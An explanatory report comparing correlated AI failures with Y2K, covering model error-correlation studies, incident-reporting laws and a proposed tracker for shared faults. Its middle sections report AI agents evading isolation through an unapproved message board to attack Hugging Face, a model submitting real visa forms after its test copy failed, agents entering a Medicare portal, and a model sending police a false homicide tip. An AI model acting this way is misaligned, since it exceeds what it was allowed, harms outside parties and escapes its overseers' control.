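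*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered the most models, more than 350 in all. In one of its datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

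The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar pattern across 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar ability from other developers. If this trend continues, firms that each choose the best model available will be more likely to fail together.

Shared errors make majority votes among models less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered questions about Colombian law, and those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a firm without the answer key could not have known which model to believe.

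Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated much of Knight and Leveson's experiment with 12 models in place of students. The models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests and another fails 20, they would share two failures on average if they failed independently. The models' programs shared far more failures than independence would produce.

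Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the versions. The problems had precise specifications with one correct behaviour. Real tasks are usually vaguer, so models might share more misreadings in practice.

A country would worry most about all the models failing at once, which r for pairs of models predicts poorly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and on 16 of them (3.3%) every model was wrong. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise r had predicted 0.11%, about a thirtieth of the actual rate. On a harder set of 200 questions, all the models failed together on 3%, against a prediction of 0.5%.

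### How far to trust the error studies

Some of the overlap reflects how hard the questions are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will appear to agree too much if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so what counts as excess agreement depends on the baseline. This objection is weaker against the results of Kim and colleagues, because difficulty alone would not make two models choose the same wrong option, although a tempting wrong option might.

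The distinction matters little for predicting simultaneous failures, because a case that is hard for every model will cause the same problem at every firm that gives it to one. It matters more for choosing a remedy, since changing suppliers will not help if every supplier's model fails on the same case.

The measurements also vary a lot with the task, so a tracker could not use one value of r for each pair of companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) scored GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training text and similar training methods as reasons, but also reports signs that the models had seen some of the outcomes in training. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks. Claude and Gemini correlated at only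 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90.

Researchers have shown similar errors only in tests and simulations. In one simulation, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 firms screen real résumés, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and would have struggled with human recruiters too. Others may have been rejected by every firm because of one shared mistake, and no single firm would have noticed anything wrong.

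### Agents influencing one another

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on computer security tasks. It meant to isolate them from each other, but they found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board. They sent about 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack as a coordinated, multi-day hack.

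The agents clearly influenced one another, since they shared what they found and ran joint projects on the board. It is less clear how many of the 700 would have misbehaved anyway. They all ran on OpenAI's models, so they may have had similar tendencies from the start. Researchers had also given the models about 200 impossible tasks, which Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress thought had essentially triggered the incident. Running the same tasks with and without the message board would show how much the communication added.

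The attack harmed a real company, but the agents all belonged to one developer and the harm did not reach several sectors. OpenAI responded by promising stricter isolation, closer monitoring and a faster way to pause work after a security alert. Nobody has documented agents from different organisations setting off a chain of failures across the economy. Such a chain will become easier to imagine as more firms let their agents negotiate, trade or exchange files with other firms' agents.

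### The date fault and AI compared

| | Date fault | Correlated AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | known years in advance | often unknown until something fails |
| When it will strike | mostly 1 January 2000 | any day |
| Testing a repair | set the clock forward and run the system | try sample cases, which may miss the one that matters |
| After the repair | the system stays fixed unless someone alters it | the provider's next update may change its behaviour |
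| Who is responsible | usually the system's user or a supplier it could name | perhaps a company several suppliers away |

The difference over ownership is one of degree, since it was already hard to trace CyberCash's users and embedded chips. AI could make tracing harder because a supplier can change the model inside its product without sending the customer anything new. Even specialists cannot always tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found two models, one sold by Google and the other by the software company Writer, that chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, but knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

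AI failures have no known date, so monitoring for them would have to be permanent. The ICC could keep watch around the clock because it had to do so for only a few days. A permanent centre of the same size would be expensive, and its staff would spend nearly all their time waiting. Preparation would also be harder to sustain without a fixed deadline like the one every chief executive knew in 1999.

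Test results for AI models also go out of date faster than those for date faults. Chrysler could set a plant's clocks to 31 December 1999, see what failed and repair it. The results of a similar test on an AI model apply only to the version tested. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends remeasuring the correlation between models whenever one is updated. A firm that chose two providers in spring because their errors rarely matched might find by autumn that this was no longer true, even though the firm had changed nothing itself.

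Some parts of the job have become easier. CyberCash could not reach all its customers and had to rely on them to install its fix. An AI provider that runs a model on its own servers can log which account used which version and when, and can restore an earlier version for all customers at once without waiting for them to install anything. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike crashed had to be repaired in person, but OpenAI corrected its 3 September routing error on its own systems.

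Rolling back does not always work so well. During the November outage, Microsoft said some of its earlier recovery changes had not worked as expected. Firms that run their own copies of an open-weight model are in a similar position to CyberCash's merchants, because the developer may have no record of them and cannot replace their copies.

Outsiders can also test AI systems for shared faults in advance, which was hardly possible with the date fault in 1999. A hospital, for example, could not test its power company's control room. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* gave 67 models from 21 families the same questions, and anyone with a modest budget could repeat such a test every month. These tests would find only the errors that the testers had thought to ask about.

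A provider can use logs to find every customer that received a faulty version, but not to find out which answers were wrong or what people did as a result. Similarly, the error in the British hospitals' pathology software was discovered only when someone noticed its effect on patients.

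## Who collects reports of AI failures and dependencies today

A fault in a shared AI model may appear as a few odd results at each of many organisations, so somebody has to collect and compare them. For Y2K, the President's Council, the ICC and the IYCC did most of that work. For AI, regulators, standards bodies and private companies each do some of it, and most started within the last two years.

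### Coordinators in Washington

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main tester of AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, in addition to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

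On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day government review of the most capable models before their release. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities. In August officials discussed a draft of the review framework with Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Fortune, 2026). A hospital choosing a model will therefore struggle to find out what the government checked, whereas in 1999 it could at least read the President's Council's summaries.

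The review was voluntary, but ten days after the order the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow. The models came back on 30 June. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes a "pickup game" in which the government and the company made up the rules as they went. The withdrawal also shows that a government can itself cause a shared outage, because everyone who relied on either model lost it for more than two weeks.

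At the end of September the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord in which they promised to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he confirmed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as head of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the other leaders:

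- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The President's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". An AI model that many power companies share might come under the first subject, but nobody has said so.

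Like Koskinen, Clayton has direct access to the president. But he and his three colleagues all have other full-time jobs, as Sally Katzen did when she supervised Y2K work at OMB. The Force has also concentrated on the companies that build AI models, whereas Koskinen's working groups dealt mostly with organisations that used computers.

The Force has told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to the White House, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The demand therefore seems to rest on political pressure, as Koskinen's requests to private firms did.

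Bailey doubts that such arrangements last, because each new president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, though much of the technical work behind it survived at CAISI. The risk of revocation mattered less for the President's Council, which also rested on an executive order but had to last only two years.

### What the federal guidance counts as an incident

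An Anthropic model's filing of real visa forms is a good example of the incidents that worry US officials. Anthropic was testing the model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

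On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

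According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. They should also keep evidence, tell affected parties, and check that containment works before they restart an agent.

The new definitions count near-misses, so a company would report an agent that nearly escaped its limits even though nothing went wrong. This improves on the ICC's colour ratings, which did not show when an organisation was down to its last backup.

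But the definition leaves out most of the ways AI systems can fail together. It excludes shared outages, because no agent has done anything, as well as updates that make a model's answers worse and mistakes that several companies' models have in common. It also excludes actions that an attacker induces by hiding instructions in text an agent reads, even if the same trick works on every company that uses the model, because those actions count as instructed.

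The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test AI agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that none of the organisations harmed by the agents were training or testing them. He counts about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and puts the likely total at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. He has an interest in the argument because he sells security services to potential victims, but he is right that the guidance gives them little to follow.

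NIST may fill part of this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its general guidance on responding to computer incidents and is considering a second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that could cause harm. People at a NIST workshop had pointed out that a technically secure system can still do harm by giving wrong answers.

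### Who must report by law

The EU and some American states have gone further and made reporting compulsory for certain companies:

| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | the developer | the European Commission's AI Office | "without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | the company that provides the system | the authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
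| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | developers of the largest models | the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | developers of the largest models | an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The EU's reporting rule for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice gives specific deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The reporting rule for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring, lending and power networks, will have little effect for now. The EU has postponed the main obligations for those systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

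The EU system is the better of the two for finding shared faults. Organisations that use a high-risk system have to tell its provider about a serious incident, and national authorities have to pass every report on to the European Commission. The Commission could therefore notice the same fault in hospital software in Spain and Poland, but only if both reports named the underlying model, which the software's seller might not know in detail.

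All these laws set the reporting threshold by how much harm a single incident does. In the EU, a serious incident involves a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. California's definition is narrower and mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If a faulty update led 5,000 firms to pay a few wrong invoices each, probably none of them would have to report it. The CyberCash fault similarly caused few duplicate charges for any one merchant.

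### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. For comparison, the IYCC's warning about dialysis machines took about a day.

A reporting delay includes the time a company takes to notice what its AI did and the time it then takes to tell anyone. The deadlines in these laws generally start when the company finds out, so they shorten only the second part. It is unclear how OpenAI's 84 days divide between the two.

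On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not detect this for 72 days, and told the police in early October. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have saved a few days at most, because most of the delay came before detection. Hoefer writes that the police criticised the delay in both detecting and reporting the tip. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm a breach its Gemini model carried out in May.

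The American state laws also probably would not have covered either case, because nobody is known to have died or been injured. Even if they had, a California report would have gone to a state emergency office, which has no duty to tell an Australian ministry. The federal guidance recommends telling affected parties, but it is voluntary and appeared five weeks after OpenAI had told Australia.

Delays this long would make it very hard to use such reports to stop a fault from spreading. If the same weakness had let agents into similar portals elsewhere, the operators of those portals would have gone nearly three months without a warning. They might also have been looking for an attacker when the cause was a test.

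### Protection for companies that report

AI companies have much weaker protection than the 1998 disclosure law gave firms that reported on Y2K. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the EU's AI Act requires regulators to protect trade secrets. Neither rule gives companies general protection against having their disclosures used against them.

Hoefer explains that a useful report states what failed, when engineers found out, and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff or prosecutor trying to prove what the company knew would want the same facts. Hoefer also notes that GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has recommended finding ways to encourage early and candid reports.

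The federal arrangements could easily discourage reporting. The FTC's chairman helps lead the Force that wants the reports. On 13 October the Attorney General set up a Justice Department task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, and made it the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force is meant to pursue people who misuse AI, such as foreign states and fraudsters. But it will also write guidance on how prosecutors should assess companies' compliance, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company's lawyer would want to know whether an incident report could reach those prosecutors, and it's hard to see what the government could promise without a new law.

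Recent events may also discourage companies from sharing information with the government. In March 2026 the Defense Secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let its Claude models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bailey observes that a developer with that label cannot easily give the government a clear picture of what is coming. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that, after the June withdrawal, an executive who found a dangerous biological capability in a new model might hesitate to tell officials.

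### Finance's registers of suppliers

Finance has come closest to the dependency map that nobody drew in 1999. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts with outside suppliers of computing services. For an important function, such as making payments, the register also covers:

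- how quickly the firm aims to restore the function after a failure
- how hard the supplier would be to replace, and whether the firm has a plan for leaving it
- which subcontractors stand behind the supplier, and where each comes in the chain

These data are much better than the Y2K planners' data because they include recovery targets, which give supervisors a time to plan around. Firms also identify suppliers with standard company codes, so supervisors can merge the registers and count how many banks rely on the same supplier. In 1999, the 43 federal agencies with lists of partners had no way to do this.

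The European financial supervisors merged the registers and used them in November 2025 to designate 19 suppliers as critical, which puts those companies under direct EU oversight. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, though banks can rent AI models through those cloud companies.

The registers would still be a poor guide to which banks share an AI model. They record companies and types of service, and none of the 19 service types is specific to AI. A bank might list Microsoft for cloud software without recording which model, or which version, it uses to answer customers. Subcontractors appear only if they support an important function, so a coding assistant could easily be missing. Supervisors collect the registers once a year, and a provider may replace a model several times between collections.

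A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can then set rules for them, test their resilience and require them to report incidents. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any company. The House of Commons Treasury Committee complained about this in a January 2026 report on AI in financial services.

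The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system for the G20 countries, has been trying to measure reliance on AI directly. In a November 2024 report, it warned that financial firms might come to depend on a few AI suppliers and make similar decisions because they use similar models. In an October 2025 follow-up, it proposed indicators that authorities could track and found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring, with gaps in their data and no common definitions. Loose definitions had also made NERC's Y2K readiness figures hard to compare in 1998.

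Outside finance, there seems to be no equivalent of the DORA register for AI. A hospital group may know which AI products it has bought, but no health authority is known to combine such lists to check whether the products rely on the same model.

### Watching for failures as they happen

No government runs a live watch like the ICC's for AI services. During the outages of 3 September, the public learned what was happening from the companies' status pages, user complaints on Downdetector and journalists. These sources quickly show when a service is down, but not when it keeps running and gives wrong answers.

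Financial supervisors in the EU get the fastest official reports. A financial firm must send a first notice of a major computer failure within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If an AI provider's failure stopped payments at several banks, supervisors would probably know the same day. They would not learn that hospitals or courts had the same problem unless someone told them.

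The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that draws on press reports and describes them with AI-generated text. One entry from July, OECD's *US and UAE Launch Joint Military AI Task Force* (2026), concerns a plan to develop military AI. According to the attached explanation, the article mentions no actual harm, malfunction or misuse. The monitor is useful for seeing what the press has covered, but it could not have listed the Medicare portal breach during the 84 days before the public heard of it.

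### Links between countries

No network like the IYCC's collects reports of AI failures, though smaller arrangements exist. The AI safety institutes of several countries began working together in 2024, mainly on testing. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process includes a voluntary framework under which companies publish accounts of how they manage AI risks. Governments updated the framework in May 2026, but according to Brookings, the texts that G7 leaders adopted in June did not mention it.

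The newest arrangement is a channel for AI incidents between the United States and China, which Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up at their September summit in Washington. The reason for having one, according to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, is that if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

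The missile-warning centre in Colorado had a similar purpose in 1999, but the AI channel was still largely undefined in mid-November. Stephen Wu, an investor, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were whether the text defined an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the channel. He wondered whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

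When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both positions are compatible with an incident channel, since the Y2K coordinators also shared information without accepting common rules. Analysts saw new American curbs on AI chips as a more immediate risk to relations, CNA reported in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

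### A weekly council and a fusion centre

Two former officials have proposed new bodies to close some of these gaps. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, calls for an AI risks council in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026). It would meet every week and bring together technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near-misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of Chinese models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was.

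Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, what was still unknown, and what to do. It would go to one senior White House official with the power to order more testing or call an emergency response. Easterly says this needs no new agency or law, and cites a joint group that CISA ran with technology companies and infrastructure operators, in which competitors shared sensitive information.

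The weekly meeting and the named official are the best parts of the plan. The ICC also had a fixed reporting schedule, and Koskinen was the obvious person to call. A weekly meeting might also have shortened OpenAI's 84 days, because someone would have regularly asked each company what its agents had been doing.

Her evidence is weaker. She lists warnings that people ignored before the September 11 attacks, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. Anyone who starts with disasters will find warnings before most of them, but will miss the warnings about disasters that never happened. There were many of these before Y2K, including forecasts of long blackouts and a global recession. A council that asked every week for the most dangerous plausible story would need to track how often it had been wrong.

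Easterly's council also has the wrong members for spotting correlated failures. AI companies know what their models did in testing, but banks and hospitals would notice when several products started making the same mistake. A classified assessment could not easily reach those banks and hospitals either. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, writing before her proposal, warned that security agencies tend towards secrecy and central control and have little experience of domestic regulation. They also feared "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with whatever they happen to hear about and miss what companies hide. A voluntary council could have the same problem.

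Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed an AI threat fusion centre in July. It would be a standing body where companies and intelligence agencies share classified information about people trying to misuse AI, starting with biological weapons. Companies would supply suspicious patterns of use and dangerous findings about their models, but not identifiable user logs. The government would supply intelligence on real threats so that companies could build safeguards against them.

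She sets out the obstacles herself:

- Security clearances take a long time, and only American citizens can get them, so most of an AI company's staff would never see the information.
- Export control law may forbid a company to pass on weapons-related findings, and breaking it can be a crime, so silence may be the safer choice.
- Competitors who pool information may break antitrust law.
- Companies would need protection from lawsuits and a guarantee that regulators and police could not use what they shared, and some of this might require Congress.

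The 1998 disclosure law dealt with both the antitrust and the lawsuit problems for Y2K, and Congress passed it within three months of receiving a draft from the White House. That is some evidence that a narrow law can pass quickly. But the Y2K law covered a fault that nobody was exploiting, for a period that everybody knew would end, and the sharing that Hersman wants has neither advantage.

Her centre would do little about correlated failures even if it worked perfectly, because it would look for malicious people, who do not cause most shared faults. She does not claim it would do more, and says it should fill gaps in classified sharing and leave other incidents to existing bodies such as the ISACs. Michael's reporting system, if it goes ahead, may do some of what both proposals call for, but neither Easterly nor Hersman proposes recording which organisations rely on which model.

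Set against the Y2K bodies, the arrangements at the end of 2026 look like this:

| Function | Who did it for Y2K | Who does it for AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to coordinate | President's Council | Super Intelligence Force, with a 120-day clock; the EU's AI Office for its largest models | partly filled |
| Reports of severe incidents | ICC, during the rollover | developers, under EU and California law, and New York law from January 2027 | filled on paper, though reports may come late |
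| Protected disclosure | the 1998 Act | confidentiality rules in California and the EU, but no broad protection from lawsuits | partly filled |
| Readiness reports | trade associations, bank examiners | CAISSI tests models; almost nobody outside finance checks whether users could manage without them | partly filled |
| Dependency register, finance | scattered lists and exercises | DORA registers in the EU | filled for suppliers, empty for models |
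| Dependency register, other sectors | scattered lists and exercises | nobody | empty |
| Live monitoring across sectors | ICC | nobody in government; status pages and Downdetector show outages | empty |
| International link | IYCC | US-China channel, not yet defined; cooperation between safety institutes | partly filled |

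## Building a tracker for correlated AI failures

Anyone trying to spot these failures would need a list of who relies on which AI component, and a steady supply of fault reports to compare with it. Building this would take about seven steps. All of them have some precedent, but nobody has tried the parts that involve naming AI models:

| Step | Closest precedent | What nobody has tried |
|---|---|---|
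| 1. Decide what counts as one event | the IYCC's warning about one make of dialysis machine | counting one model's fault across many unrelated uses |
| 2. Register shared components | the EU's registers of financial firms' suppliers | listing models and versions, and doing it outside finance |
| 3. Require fault reports | the ICC's status reports | making each report name the component |
| 4. Set alarm thresholds | Visa's daily count of double billings | counting across sectors, by AI component |
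| 5. Hold drills | the power industry's telecoms drill of April 1999 | withdrawing a major model from many organisations on purpose |
| 6. Protect those who report | the 1998 disclosure law, aviation safety reports | covering faults in AI systems |
| 7. Fix a review date | the closing dates of the Y2K bodies | judging a permanent watch that has no deadline |

### What to count and what to list

A tracker could have recorded the CyberCash fault as one incident, as one for each of the 7,000 merchants, or as one for each of the 470,000 duplicate charges. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem for AI. Regulators and databases define incidents differently, and nobody has settled how to count harm from one model across many deployments.

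A tracker could avoid the problem by keeping separate records of reports and events. An organisation would report a fault in its own work and when it began. If the tracker's staff suspected that several reports had the same cause, they would open an event and link the reports to it. They could unlink a report later if it turned out to have a different cause.

An organisation should also report when it switches to its backup, even if its customers noticed nothing. Sidhu and colleagues found that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near-misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

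A register entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry for a hospital |
|---|---|
| Function | drafting letters to patients who have gone home |
| Product and version | a letter-writing tool, version 4.2 |
| Model and version | model M, September update |
| Provider and platform | M's developer, through a cloud company's London region |
| Fallback | staff write the letters |
| Time until harm | two days if the tool stops, a few hours if it gets a dose wrong |

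The hospital should record separate times until harm for an outage and for a wrong dose, because a wrong dose is harder to notice. It should also record which model its fallback uses, if any, since a fallback built on M would fail along with the main product.

The platform matters because the same model can work well on one cloud service and badly on another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The bug affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, but the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The bug could therefore have affected one hospital much more than another using the same model on a different platform.

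The product version matters too. Users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for six weeks in March and April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes to the product were the cause. According to Anthropic, one of them, an instruction telling the tool to be less wordy, reduced the quality of code from three different models until engineers removed it four days later. A register that listed only models would have divided the complaints caused by that instruction among three entries.

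Everyone also has to use the same name for the same thing. The EU's financial supervisors found this difficult in a 2024 trial of their supplier registers with almost 1,000 firms. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks, though half of the rest failed fewer than five (European Banking Authority, 2024). According to Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach*, supervisors would reject future registers in which a financial firm had not given its own identifying code, and would flag missing supplier codes. AI models do not seem to have a comparable standard code, so somebody would have to issue one. The easiest way to start is probably to add fields for the model and its version to the EU registers.

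### What a report should contain

The ICC asked for reports twice a day, which would be far too often for a permanent system. According to GAO, after 7 January 2000 it had federal agencies send only one email a day until the end of the month. Organisations using AI could report faults as they find them and confirm once a week that they have nothing else to report. Without the weekly message, staff could not tell whether a firm had found no faults or had stopped taking part.

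Each report would give the component's code, the time the fault began, the symptom and whether the organisation had moved to its fallback. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI agent incidents, recommends fixed categories instead of narrative text to protect privacy. But the people who circulated the dialysis warning had to describe a symptom that no list would have included. One short free-text box that only the tracker's staff can read seems worth the privacy risk.

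### An invented example of an alarm

The numbers in this example are invented. Two hundred organisations, 20 in each of ten sectors, report faults to a tracker, and each has a fault on 1% of days. Forty of them, four per sector, use model M. One morning M's developer releases a bad update that causes faults at four of the 40, each in a different sector.

If n organisations report faults independently, each on a share q of days, the chance of k or more reports on an ordinary day is

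1 − Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summing over i from 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i organisations from n. This gives:

| What staff count | Ordinary day, on average | Day of the update, on average | Alarm level | How often chance alone reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 2 | about 6 | 6 | 1.6% of days, or six days a year |
| Reports from one of the four sectors | 0.2 | about 1.2 | 1 | 18% of days, or 66 days a year |
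| Reports naming M | 0.4 | about 4.4 | 4 | 0.07% of days, or once in four years |

Staff watching one sector would see a single report, which is not unusual. Staff watching the total would get an alarm on about 58% of such days, because the alarm requires at least two unrelated faults in addition to the four from M. Staff counting reports that name M would get an alarm on every such day.

If a bad update like this happened once a year, about four in five alarms about M would be real, compared with fewer than one in ten alarms about the total. People stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false, as the alarms about the total would be.

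But the tracker would have to run the same test on every component. With 20 components as popular as M, it would get about five false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to five reports would reduce that to about one every three years, but the tracker would then miss the bad update about 70% of the time.

The calculation also depends on knowing how many organisations use M. If the number doubled to 80 and nobody updated the register, four reports would come in by chance on about three days a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses the need for this denominator, which epidemiologists take for granted. The paper also tried to classify how AI risks were developing from incident counts alone, and found that experts had to interpret the results. After an alarm, a member of staff should therefore make phone calls before anyone issues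 a warning. Faults are also not independent. A failed cloud region would raise the count for every model running there, so staff would need to check whether the region explained the reports better than M did.

### How the alarm would fail

The example assumes that all 40 users know they are using M, but many would have bought a product from a supplier that never told them it contained M. Suppose half do not know, and two of the four faults happen at their organisations. Staff would then have two reports from 20 known users, which happens by chance on 1.7% of days, so the alarm about M would be no better than the alarm about the total. Suppliers would have to declare which models their products contain. Even that might miss some links, since Kim and colleagues found a pair of models that were nearly identical.

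People might also miss the wrong answers. If each of the four organisations had an independent 50% chance of noticing on the day, all four would report it only one time in 16. Users began complaining to Anthropic in early August 2025, but the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only in late August.

Late reports would spread the evidence over several days. If the four organisations reported on four different days, each day would have only one extra report naming M, and a third of ordinary days have at least one anyway. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for driverless-car incidents in a public database that relies on press reports. Mandatory reports should arrive much faster, but staff would still need to count faults by the day they began. They could also count by the week, but an alarm set at seven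 reports a week would go off by chance about every ten months, compared with every four years for the daily alarm.

### The case for using providers' logs instead

A sceptic could say that a tracker is unnecessary because the companies that run the models already have better data. Their logs record who used which version and when, and the companies can check millions of requests for a sudden change. Hospitals would not have to fill in forms, and there would be no central list to steal.

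Y2K offers some support for tracking who uses each system. Just before the rollover, some British card readers failed because they looked four days ahead. According to GAO, the government's millennium centre could say that the problem affected about 5% of bank-supplied terminals and was largely fixed by the morning of 30 December. The banks presumably knew who had these terminals. CyberCash did not know who all its users were, and its fault lasted for weeks.

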